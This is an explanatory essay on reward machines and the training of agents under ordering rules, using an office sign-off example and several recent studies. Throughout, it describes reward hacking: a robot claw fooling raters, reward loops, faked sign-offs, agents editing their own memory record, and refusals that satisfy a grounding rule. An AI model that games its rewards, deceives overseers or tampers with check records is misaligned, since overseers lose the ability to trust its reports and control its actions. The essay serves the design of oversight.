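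The nearest documented case is a robotics experiment described in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems. People watched short clips and judged whether a robotic claw had grasped an object. The robot learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be grasping it. People's approval therefore no longer showed that the robot could pick anything up. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

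The same approach would work for the office. The approval screen could show the finished report next to a list of the confidential files the agent had read, and the sign-off could apply only to that version. Any later edit would return the machine to Restricted. To stop repeated requests, the designer could add a "refused" event that moves the machine to a memory state where a new request counts only after the agent has changed the report. These additions make the table longer, but a person could still check it.

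### Rewards the agent can collect again

The office table already has a fault of this kind. It gives a reward of 0.3 for every confidential read and 1 for every permitted send. In the three-step task, the agent can do each only once. But the machine accepts events in any order, so in a 50-step episode an agent could send the same report 50 times and collect a total reward of 50.

Suppose the designer fixes this by rewarding only the first confidential read and ending the episode at the first permitted send. The one-step agent still never asks for a sign-off, so the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each return from Restricted to Clear.

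Now the agent can read another confidential file for a reward of 0, obtain a sign-off for −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, and repeat. In 50 steps it has time for 24 rounds and a send, for a total of 0.3 + 24 × 0.4 + 1 = 10.9, compared with 1.7 for doing the job in three steps. The agent never breaks the rule and every event is genuine, but it interrupts someone 24 times for no reason.

Dharna and colleagues describe two well-known loops like this one. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but scored 20% higher on average than human players. In StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover so they could damage them again.

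Checking that no loop through the memory states has a positive total, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues require, would catch both faults in the office. *Potential-based reward shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, avoids the faulty bonus in the first place. The designer gives each memory state a number Φ(u), its potential, and adds to each step's reward

F = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

Without a discount, this is simply the change in potential. If Clear has a potential of 0.5 and Restricted has 0, returning to Clear still earns 0.5, but leaving it costs 0.5. Around the loop, the additions cancel:

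[Φ(Restricted) − Φ(Clear)] + [Φ(Clear) − Φ(Restricted)] = 0

Each round now loses 0.1, the cost of the sign-off. With a discount, the additions over an episode of T steps sum to

γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀)

because everything in between cancels. If the potential at the end of an episode is always 0, only −Φ(u₀) remains. That is the same whatever the agent does, so the additions can't change which policy is best. They can't repair a bad reward either. An agent that earned 0.3 for every read would still read all day.

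Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials automatically for simple reward machines. Their algorithm assumes that the agent can make any event happen at will, and repeats the update

v(u) ← max over σ of [δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ))]

until the values stop changing. It then sets Φ(u) = −v(u), with terminal states at 0. In their example, an agent earns 1 for delivering coffee to an office, and the episode ends without a reward if it breaks a decoration. With γ = 0.9, the value v is 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1 afterwards. The rewards, including the additions, are then:

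| Event | Before coffee | After coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Gets coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| Breaks a decoration | 0.9 | 1 |
| Reaches the office | 0.09 | 2 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the agent earns a positive reward for breaking a decoration. Full-horizon training handles this because getting the coffee and then delivering it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. In their experiments, shaping helped ordinary reinforcement learning in grid worlds but not in continuous ones.

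An agent trained to consider only the current step would break a decoration as soon as it could, because that earns 0.9, more than any other action available before it has the coffee. The guarantee about shaping concerns total rewards, which a one-step learner ignores. With the opposite sign, Φ(u) = v(u), getting coffee earns 0, doing nothing earns −0.09 and breaking a decoration earns −0.9, which puts the actions in the right order. This is the overseer's forecast from earlier sections minus the value of the current state, and subtracting that value doesn't change which action is best.

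The size of the potentials also matters for a one-step learner in the three-step office task. Let d be Clear's potential minus Restricted's. The agent asks for a sign-off only if −0.1 + d is above 0. It reads the confidential file only if 0.3 − d is above 0.1, the reward for the public file. With d = 0.15, it does both and then sends the report, for a total of 1.2 under the original table. With d = 0.5, it avoids the confidential file and earns 1.1.

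### A record the agent can edit

If the machine's memory is stored in a file in the agent's workspace, or in a database the agent can log in to, the agent can write "Clear" into it directly, without having to fool a detector or persuade a manager.

The timing of the lookup also matters. A reward machine is defined to score each step using the memory state from before that step. But a language-model agent can run a whole script as a single action, and that script might change the record and then send the report. If the scoring program opens the file only after the script has finished, it reads "Clear" and gives +1.

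A designer should keep the record in a separate program that the agent isn't permitted to change, and read the memory state before each action begins. A log of events that programs can add to but not delete from also helps. The scoring program can then rebuild the memory state from the log, which takes one table lookup per event, and raise an alarm if the result differs from the stored state.

Fixing the rewards may make such protection more important. According to Dharna and colleagues, after the StarCraft researchers closed the shield loophole, their agents found a way to break the simulator itself.

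### What one-step training blocks

One-step training removes the reason to prepare the record for later, but it doesn't make the record correct. The result also depends on whether the overseer adds a forecast taken from the recorded memory state:

| Fault | One-step, no forecast | One-step, forecast from the record |
|---|---|---|
| The record is in Clear by accident | Not blocked | Not blocked |
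| The agent causes a false sign-off | Blocked | Not blocked |
| The agent uses an unlisted route | Not blocked if it pays at once | Not blocked |
| The agent seeks an easy sign-off | Blocked, but it never asks at all | Not blocked |
| The agent repeats a loop for a bonus | Blocked unless every step pays by itself | Not blocked |
| The agent edits the record for a later step | Blocked | Not blocked |
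| One script edits the record and sends | Not blocked if the lookup comes too late | Not blocked if the lookup comes too late |

An overseer who judges the action itself can refuse credit for a false sign-off, an edited record or a pointless loop, if they recognise it. This doesn't help when the record is in Clear by accident, because the agent has done nothing suspicious.

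## What changes if the agent can see the memory?

In the office calculations, the agent can see whether the machine is in Clear or Restricted. A developer could instead keep the machine inside the training software, where it sets the rewards, and leave the agent to work out from its own history whether it may send the report. Seeing the memory makes the rule easier for the agent to learn and makes the agent easier to test. It also lets the agent notice when the memory is wrong in its favour.

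### Learning with the memory in view

An agent that sees the memory state can learn on the product process, whose states are pairs of an environment state s and a memory state u, with any standard algorithm. Toro Icarte and colleagues demonstrate this with *Q-learning*. It keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in that pair and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the estimate moves part of the way towards a new target:

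q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next pair, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

This example uses the three-step office task with α = 0.5, no discount and every estimate starting at 0. By chance, the agent reads the confidential file, obtains a sign-off and sends the report. The estimate for asking falls to −0.05, because asking has a reward of −0.1 and the estimates for the next step are still 0. The estimate for sending in Clear rises to 0.5. If the agent repeats the episode, the target for asking is −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate rises to 0.175. The estimate for carrying on is still 0, so the agent now prefers to ask. One-step training leaves the maximum next-step estimate out of the target, so its estimate for asking would keep falling towards −0.1.

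### Replaying each step for every memory state

Anyone who has the reward machine can also work out what a step would have earned in a different memory state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the results *counterfactual experiences*. After a step from s to s′ with events σ, the training program stores one experience for every memory state ū:

(s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, σ), s′, δᵤ(ū, σ))

For the episode above, this doubles the data:

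| Real step | What happened | Replayed from the other state |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the confidential file in Clear | +0.3, Restricted | +0.3, Restricted |
| Obtains a sign-off in Restricted | −0.1, Clear | −0.1, Clear |
| Sends the report in Clear | +1, Clear | −5, Violated |

The replayed send moves the estimate for sending in Restricted to −2.5, so the agent learns about the penalty without ever breaking the rule.

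Replay works because the environment responds to s and a in the same way whatever the memory state is. The invented experiences therefore have the right probabilities, and Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with replay still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair. The algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning able to learn from actions its current policy wouldn't have chosen. Many methods that developers use on language models learn mostly from the model's own recent behaviour, so they would need adapting.

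In every experiment, agents with replay did better than agents that learned on the product process without it. The gap was widest for a simulated running robot that earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With replay, the robot completed nine laps per episode by the end of training, while without replay it was still no better than random after 30 million steps. When the robot reached one end while aiming for the other, that counted as a success in some memory state, so the agent with replay could learn from rewards that the ordinary learner rarely saw. On a second task, the only large reward came after the robot had run a long way in a straight line. No memory state offered such accidental successes there, and replay helped in only some of the runs. Replay also takes more computation, since the program makes one update per memory state at each step instead of a single update.

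*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) applies the same replay to tasks written in temporal logic. *About Time* (2025) extends the replay to machines with clocks, which suit deadlines such as closing a file within ten steps. Replaying every possible clock reading would take too long, so the method uses only readings close to the real one.

Replay goes wrong if what can happen depends on the memory. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that presses a button to make a cookie appear in one of two rooms. If the agent walks into a room and finds a cookie, replaying that step with the memory state "nobody has pressed the button" records something impossible. The paper's program skips replays that are impossible according to the reward machine, but this doesn't help when an outcome is possible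 in both memory states and more likely in one. The office would have this problem if its software blocked sends in Restricted and the environment state didn't show the block.

Replay should also work with one-step training, because it adds no later rewards, but nobody seems to have tried it with approval. With a simple reward machine, the extra scores can be read from the table. If a person judges each action, they would have to judge it once for every memory state, although in the office example only sends need a second judgement.

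### Why learning in stages can go wrong

A reward machine also divides a task into stages, and Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a *hierarchical* method that learns them separately. For each transition between two memory states, the agent learns a sub-policy for causing that transition. A higher-level policy chooses which transition to attempt next. The sub-policy earns the machine's usual rewards plus a bonus when it succeeds.

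When future rewards are discounted, an earlier bonus is worth more, so each sub-policy finishes its own stage as fast as it can, regardless of where that leaves the agent. In a grid world with two coffee machines, the agent goes to the nearer one even if the other is on the way to the office. The running robot sprints to the turning point, overshoots and loses time turning round. It completed about six laps, while the replay agent learned to slow down before the turn and completed nine.

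An office agent could lose time in the same way. Suppose one manager approves in one step but requires changes that take five more, while another approves in two steps and requires changes that take one more. The first route takes six steps and the second takes three, but a sub-policy for getting from Restricted to Clear would choose the first manager because that approval comes sooner.

More training doesn't fix this. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected squared error of such a learner shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k after k rounds of updates. But that error is the distance from the best choice among the given sub-policies, so the learner can converge quickly and still have only short-sighted sub-policies to choose from.

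*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) avoids the problem by giving the policy the whole remaining sequence of subgoals instead of only the next one. Its agents satisfied tasks more often and in fewer steps than agents trained with earlier methods. In the office, it might be enough to base the sub-policy's bonus on how good a position the stage ends in, which is what the overseer's forecast did for single steps. Either remedy makes an action depend on later stages again, which a developer who chose short-sighted training may not want. Separate stages work well when finishing each one quickly is also best overall, as on the long straight run, where the hierarchical agent was the fastest and most reliable.

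### Hiding the memory

In the second design, the agent has to build its own memory. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues came close to comparing the two designs directly. In the cookie task and two others like it, the agent could see only the room it was in. Agents that received the memory state of a learned machine reached the best possible policy in the cookie task and nearly reached it in the second task. Agents with recurrent networks did better than random but made little progress, although they also received the event detector's output.

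Those agents differed in their training algorithms too, so memory may not explain the whole gap. But the researchers also tested an agent with the same algorithm and network design as one of the successful agents. It had no recurrent network, and it saw the last ten observations instead of the memory state. Those observations should have given it enough information, yet it also made little progress.

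Allchin's July 2026 study examines what recurrent networks learn about a hidden automaton when their only reward comes at the end. At each step, the agent has probability c of choosing the symbol the automaton reads, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The main experiments set c to 0.5. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

The automaton is known to the experimenter, so the best achievable result is too. Let V(q, n) be the chance of success from state q with n symbols to go, if the agent plays perfectly. With no symbols left, V is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. Before that,

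V(q, n) = c · max V(δ(q, a), n − 1) + (1 − c) · average V(δ(q, a), n − 1)

where δ(q, a) is the state that symbol a leads to, and both the maximum and the average are over symbols. Allchin divides the agent's success rate by this value, so a score of 1 means perfect play.

In the *parity* task, the string must contain an even number of 1s. The agent always succeeds if it controls the last symbol and knows the count so far. If the environment picks the last symbol, the agent succeeds half the time. Perfect play therefore succeeds 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time. Random play succeeds half the time, so its score relative to perfect play is 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. In the *mod-3* task, the string must be a binary number divisible by three, and random play scores 0.48.

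The second measurement is a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the automaton's true state from the network's internal activity. Its score is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Allchin compared A2C, a fairly weak training algorithm, with PPO, which makes several limited updates from each batch of episodes. He ran each algorithm both with the final reward credited in full to every action and with it discounted for earlier actions. The figures are averages over five runs.

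| Training | Parity, reward | Parity, probe | Mod-3, reward | Mod-3, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The same kind of network reaches probe scores of about 0.46 and 0.60 when trained directly to identify the state, so even the best agents here represented the state less clearly than their networks could have. Five times as much training raised A2C with full credit to 0.95 on mod-3, where its probe score was 0.34. The extra training changed nothing on parity.

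### Automata that never forget

Parity is so hard to track because it is one of the permutation automata mentioned earlier, whose symbols only rearrange the states. A 1 swaps "even" and "odd", and a 0 leaves them alone. No symbol resets the count, so if an observer loses track once, every later answer is wrong.

Allchin suggests that random symbols also hide the effect of early actions. After a single later symbol that the environment picks at random, even and odd are equally likely whatever the agent did before, so the final reward carries no information about the earlier action. For an agent that hasn't yet learned to react to what it sees, an action's effect on the reward lasts only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Allchin presents this as a likely mechanism, since an agent that reacts to later symbols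 can avoid it.

A larger test with PPO used 153 new random automata. An automaton failed the probe if the trained networks achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing.

| Automata | Failed the probe | State recovered, reward below 0.85 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 others | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Automata rarely earned a high reward without tracking the state. Among the 106 that failed the probe, the median reward was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85. In this setting, an overseer who looked only at reward would usually have noticed that something was wrong, but couldn't have told whether the agent had lost track of the state or was using it badly.

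In the office machine, a sign-off leads to Clear from either state and a confidential read leads to Restricted from either state, so the machine is not a permutation automaton. The memory depends only on which of these events came last, and an agent that has lost track of the state can work it out again at the next sign-off or confidential read.

In the closest of Allchin's tasks, which PPO solved, the agent has to obtain a credential, keep it and submit it later. Allchin also extracted automata from seven real process logs, including loan applications and hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and the networks learned all of them. This is encouraging for office rules, but 20 of the 50 other automata also failed the probe, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the automaton.

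The rule could become harder to learn if a single button in the office both locked and unlocked the outbox. Whether the outbox is locked would then depend on whether the number of presses is odd, which is the parity task. Separate "lock" and "unlock" buttons would avoid this, because each always leads to the same state.

### Shortcuts that fail on longer tasks

If a forbidden send always comes within eight steps of the confidential read in training, an agent that looks back only eight steps could follow the rule perfectly there. On a longer job with twenty steps between the two, it would send the report. Allchin calculated how much reward such shortcuts can earn in a task with a seven-state counter and eight symbols, where the agent controls 80% of the symbols. By remembering only the last four symbols, the agent can reach 96% of the best reward.

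Allchin also tried the method on Qwen2.5 language models. None of the six runs on that seven-state task combined high reward with an unreadable state. After direct training to name the state of counters with three or more states, the models closed 48% to 62% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy on strings of eight symbols, but only 13% to 25% on strings of 24. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better on the longer strings than the 1.5-billion one. These were small models from 2024 that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so current agents would probably do much better.

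*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit for kinds of automata that are easier to track. The paper tested 275-million-parameter models trained on sequences of up to 256 events. Transformers, the usual design for language models, learned *aperiodic* automata well at those lengths. Repeating the same events never makes an aperiodic automaton's state cycle the way it does in parity. The office machine is aperiodic. On longer sequences, one common type of transformer kept working up to roughly ten times the training length before its accuracy fell, while another type got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. An agent that sees the memory state doesn't have this problem, because it can read the current state, such as Restricted, no matter how many steps have passed.

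### Getting the agent to explore

An agent also can't learn to remember something it never encounters. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tests whether an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, makes up for a weak memory. It combines two kinds of bonus with five kinds of neural memory and a network without memory.

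In one task, the agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sent it back to the start. Without a bonus, agents with a memory succeeded 14% to 20% of the time. One bonus raised two memory designs to 56% and 63% but left two others below 20%. The network without memory fell from 6% to zero. In a second task, the agent had to go and look at an object, then remember it until it reached a fork in the corridor. With the same bonus, three designs that had been guessing at the fork rose above 90%. In a third task, the environment showed a fixed sequence to memorise, so there was nothing to explore, and the bonuses made almost no difference.

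Malegaonkar and colleagues use reward machines to explain the first result. A machine with a single memory state, which gives a reward of 1 at the goal, reproduces the reward of the invisible-path task exactly. The agent therefore gets no direct reward for remembering the path. When they added a small reward for each correct step along it, the two best designs reached 67% and 75% without any bonus. With an equally frequent reward for stepping on familiar squares, every design that had a memory stayed at 7% or less.

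Adding a small penalty for each wrong step made every agent stop exploring, and success fell to zero, even though perfect play would never incur the penalty. Adding either bonus fixed this for the better memory designs.

The office penalty could have the same effect on an agent with a hidden memory. Early in training, such an agent can't tell Clear from Restricted. If a share p of its sends are forbidden, a send earns (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p on average. If p is above one in six, the agent does better to hold every report, and once it stops sending, it gets no more evidence about when sending is allowed. If p is lower, it does better to send everything, including the forbidden reports. An agent that sees the memory avoids this problem because it estimates the value of sending separately for Clear and Restricted from the start. This follows from the office table, but nobody has tested it.

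Short-sighted training doesn't itself stop an agent from learning to remember. It limits which rewards reinforce an action, but the network can still use any earlier events in its input. The office machine also scores each send immediately, whereas Allchin's agents had to learn from one reward at the end. So an office agent trained one step at a time might learn the hidden state more easily than Allchin's results suggest, as long as each training example includes the earlier events.

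### Which design helps an overseer more?

If the memory is an input to the agent, an overseer can change it and keep everything else the same. The overseer can then check, in thousands of situations, whether the agent sends the report when the memory is Clear and holds it when the memory is Restricted. If the memory is hidden, the overseer has to write a realistic history for each test and can't test histories of every length.

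An overseer can't determine which rule an agent has learned just by watching its behaviour, because, as *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) points out, several different reward machines can make the same policy optimal. The overseer could use a probe to read the state from inside the network, but the agent doesn't necessarily use a state that the probe can read. In two of Allchin's language-model agents, the probe could still read the state after the agents' reward had collapsed below that of random play.

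The argument for hiding the memory is that a visible one gives the agent feedback on the detector. Suppose nobody is available to sign off, and each note the agent writes has an independent 10% chance of passing as a sign-off. An agent that sees the memory can write notes until the display changes to Clear. This takes ten notes on average, at a total cost of 0.5, and the send then earns 1. Under full-horizon training, it gains 0.5 by cheating. An agent with a hidden memory never learns whether a note has worked. Even its best plan for cheating, 24 notes and then a send, loses 0.68 on average, so it does better to hold the report. (One-step training without a forecast gives neither agent a reason to write the notes.)

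This protection depends on the detector's errors being unpredictable. If a certain wording always passes as a sign-off, an agent that can't see the memory can still learn that from its rewards. The agent must also infer the memory to follow the rule, and the better it gets at this, the less remains hidden from it.

A developer could also hide the memory from the agent's input but train the network to predict it. When Allchin added this to PPO on an eleven-state counter, the reward rose from 0.46 to 0.89. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found that transformers could follow shuffled variables in a program only when they were frequently shown the state during training. An overseer could then compare the agent's prediction with the memory and investigate when they differ. But if the detector makes the same mistake throughout training, the network will learn to predict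 the mistake, and the comparison won't reveal it.

For the office, showing the agent the memory seems better than hiding it. The state depends only on the last sign-off or confidential read, so a capable agent could infer it anyway. Hiding it would conceal little and make the agent harder to test. The agent should be able to read the record but not change it. Seeing the memory can make cheating worthwhile for the agent, but an alarm for repeated notes would catch this.

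## What happened when language-model agents were trained on rules about order?

Most of the learning results so far come from grid worlds, simulated robots and small networks. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) come closest to training a language-model agent on something like the office rule. They wrote procedures as logical rules about an agent's tool calls, scored each finished run by how much of the procedure the agent had followed, and trained a small model on that score. The model became more compliant and more accurate. But they applied the score to the whole run, so the experiment doesn't test approving single steps.

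### Rules about a log of tool calls

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a search function or a program that opens files. AgentLTL records the name of the tool, the arguments the agent gave it, the result and the call's position in the run. A rule is a formula about this list. It can use the temporal operators introduced earlier, along with ready-made conditions such as these:

- Called(t): the agent called tool t at some point.
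- CalledN(t, n, =): the agent called t exactly n times.
- Before(t₁, t₂): the first call to t₁ came before the first call to t₂.
- InOrder(t₁, …, tₖ): the agent called these tools in this order, possibly with other calls in between.

A rule can also cover every item of a given kind in the log, such as every file the agent opened. The program lists the items and checks the rule for each one separately. This fixes the earlier problem with "every opened file is eventually closed", where plain temporal logic couldn't distinguish file A from file B.

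The ready-made conditions are crude because Before compares only first calls. Suppose the office agent reads a confidential file, obtains a sign-off and sends a report, then reads a second confidential file and sends another report without asking again. Before(read, signoff) and Before(signoff, send) are both true, although the second send breaks the rule. If the agent instead abandons the job and sends nothing, it doesn't break the rule, but Before(signoff, send) is false because it requires both calls to occur. The office rule needs the full temporal formula, with custom conditions that test which call the agent made at the current step, and the language allows both.

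### Scoring a finished run

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers:

| Layer | What the rules check | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent took the right branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2 |
| 2 | Arguments that come straight from the task description | 1.5 |
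| 3 | The order of the whole sequence of calls | 4 |
| 4 | The order within pairs of calls | 3 |
| 5 | The number of calls to each tool | 3 |
| 6 | Exact arguments, including values computed along the way | 1 |

The sixth layer has a low weight because one early arithmetic error makes every later argument wrong. Layers 3 to 5 carry about 73% of the total weight.

In one example, the agent calls tool A to get three numbers, calls tool B on each of them, and adds up the results with tool D. Six rules apply, with weights of 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 2, for a total of 17. An agent that follows all of them scores 1. If it calls D before B, it breaks one rule with a weight of 4 and scores 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76. If it never calls D, it breaks three rules, because both ordering rules that mention D also fail. It then scores 1 − 9/17, or about 0.47.

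Compliance makes up half of the training reward:

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e⁻ᵈ

A is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The distance d is the number of edits that would turn the agent's list of calls into a reference list from a correct run. Adding, removing or replacing a call counts as 1, and changing only its arguments counts as 0.5.

In the example, an agent that follows the procedure but reports the wrong total earns 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.775. An agent that calls D too early but reports the right total has a distance of 2 and earns about 0.67. The procedure therefore counts for more than the answer here, but an agent that breaks the order still keeps two thirds of the reward. In the three-step office task, by contrast, the 5-point penalty is larger than everything the agent could gain. To use this score for the office task, a designer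 would have to weight the sign-off rule far more heavily than the others, or fail any run in which the agent broke it.

### Ordering was the weakest layer

Elkoussy and Perez first tested seven models that hadn't been trained on these rules, using 12 types of task. The models had from 26 billion to about a trillion parameters. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like "tool_a", so the models couldn't guess the procedure from the names. A correct run took 2 to 50 calls.

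Every model did worst on layer 3, the order of the whole sequence. The best model passed 69% of these checks and the worst passed 11%, while all seven passed at least 86% of the checks on the number of calls. The models mostly called the right tools the right number of times, but in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the sequence checks, so checking only final answers would not have revealed the ordering errors.

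Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models take shortcuts when following the procedure becomes laborious, for instance by making several calls at once instead of one after another. Some of these violations were probably harmless. The sequence rule lists the calls from one correct run, but an agent that has to process five independent numbers and add up the results can process the numbers in any order. An overseer who derives rules from a single good example will also penalise other good ways of doing the job.

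### Training a small model

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 300 short tasks of about three to seven calls each. The table compares the model before and after training. The first four rows cover short tasks it had not trained on, and the last row covers the full benchmark of longer tasks.

| Test | Compliance | Correct answers | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
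| Familiar patterns, new numbers (83 tasks) | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| Familiar patterns, some with an extra call at the start or end (100) | 0.619 → 0.769 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 6.2 → 5.6 |
| Two patterns left out of training (39) | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 6.3 → 5.8 |
| Familiar patterns, new tool names (39) | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Full benchmark (360) | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 50.5 → 9.1 |

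The gains on new patterns and new tool names suggest that the model learned more than fixed sequences. On the full benchmark, the untrained model often cycled through the tools without making progress, so the drop in calls is mostly an improvement. But correct runs of medium difficulty take roughly 10 to 30 calls, so the trained model, which averages 9.1, probably stopped too early on some of the longer tasks.

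One type of task, which combined nested loops with a choice of tool inside the inner loop, stayed at 0% correct. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the compliance score can't guide a model that never produces even part of a correct run.

After training, the model did worse on a simpler nested-loop pattern. It solved one of seven such tasks, down from six, and its compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. The researchers call the earlier success a "near-vacuous pass", in which very short runs satisfied permissive rules without carrying out the loop. That doesn't explain how the model got six correct answers before training, and seven tasks are too few to settle the matter.

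It is also hard to tell how much the rules contributed to the gains, because Elkoussy and Perez don't report a comparison run that rewarded only correct answers. A quarter of the reward was for closeness to the reference run, which teaches the right order without any rules. The rules came from the same reference runs, so both terms rewarded the model for reproducing a known solution. An office overseer has no such solution for a new job. The tools were also synthetic, so events weren't hard to detect as they are in an office. The result comes from one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

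### The same credit for every step

The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is common for language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes how it works for agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

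where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then applies this one advantage to every token the model wrote in that attempt. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

The first call in a run therefore gets credit for what the last call achieved. This is full-horizon training, which uses the hindsight that MONA excludes.

In the office example with the fooled detector, faking the sign-off earned a recorded total of 1.25 and obtaining a real one earned 1.2. Suppose half the attempts in a group fake the sign-off and half obtain a real one. The mean is 1.225 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so every token gets an advantage of about +1 in the faked runs and about −1 in the honest runs. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a reward gap of 0.05 has almost the same effect as a gap of 5.

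*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely over several steps, scores whole runs because correct labels for single steps are usually lacking. For rules about order, a reward machine could supply those labels.

*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to one-step training. It uses training situations built from the middle of recorded jobs. In some, the agent lacks information that the next tool needs, so it must ask the user or look the information up first. If it calls the tool too early, the run ends with no reward. Before this training, Qwen3-8B noted a missing value in its reasoning 95% of the time but asked for it only 65% of the time. In one case it decided to ask for a phone number and then made one up.

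The researchers compared several kinds of training on these situations, including one that scored only the agent's next action as right or wrong and one that scored a short interaction by its outcome. On a benchmark of tool use over several turns, the agent trained on single actions scored slightly lower than the agent trained on outcomes (51.9% versus 53.0%). In a test with no suitable tool available, the untrained model hallucinated tool use 59.8% of the time. Training on outcomes raised that rate to 62.2%, while training on single actions lowered it to 55.6%.

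This is mildly encouraging for one-step training, but the two reward schemes differed in more than their horizon. The scores also came from reference actions rather than an overseer's forecast, and no reward machine tracked the history.

### A rule that refusals satisfy

In a separate test without any training, Elkoussy and Perez checked whether agents based their answers on what they had read. They asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 open-source Python projects. The *grounding rule* was

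for every name e in the answer, e appears in a file that the agent read

where "names" are file paths, functions and other identifiers. The two larger models mostly answered from memory. With ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5-397B was right about half the time, but none of its answers satisfied the rule.

The researchers then told the agents to state only what they had read, and to say they didn't know if they couldn't find the answer. All three models satisfied the rule more often, with Gemma-4-31B's rate rising from 1.6% to about 13%. But 71% of Gemma's grounded answers were refusals, as were 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's. Refusals satisfy the rule automatically because they contain no names to check. At most 4.1% of any model's answers were both grounded and correct.

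Under their instructions, refusing was better than guessing, so the agents hadn't cheated. But if a developer used this rule as the only reward, an agent could earn the maximum reward by refusing every question.

The rule also accepted wrong answers. Qwen3.5-9B often opened a file and then wrongly named it as the one that defined the function. Under ordinary instructions, nearly half of this model's answers were grounded but wrong.

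The office rule forbids sending a report without a sign-off, so an agent can also satisfy it by never sending a report. One-step training without a forecast produced an agent that did this. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *MENTOR* from a travel manual, where the ordering rules would let an agent check the distance of a trip and then stop without booking anything. They add a duty to make the booking, and their program doesn't let the agent finish while a duty remains open.

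A duty to answer the Python questions should apply only if the task is possible, because otherwise it would punish an agent that couldn't find the function. Lu and colleagues address this in their training data by pairing situations in which the agent should decline with nearly identical ones in which it should act. An agent that always declined would lose reward in the second kind.

### Checking the rules at run time

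The same rules can also be used to block an agent's forbidden calls without any training. Elkoussy and Perez tried two methods with the seven models. *Block-and-warn* stops a call that breaks a rule and tells the agent why, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. *Soft-block* doesn't let the repeated call through, and it ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Both methods can enforce only rules that an agent can break irreversibly before the run ends.

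| Model | Compliance: no checks / block-and-warn / soft-block | Correct answers: no checks / block-and-warn / soft-block |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 0.717 / 0.623 | 32.5% / 30.0% / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 0.961 / 0.877 | 50.8% / 91.1% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 0.829 / 0.799 | 43.3% / 40.3% / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 0.867 / 0.530 | 55.6% / 78.6% / 32.5% |
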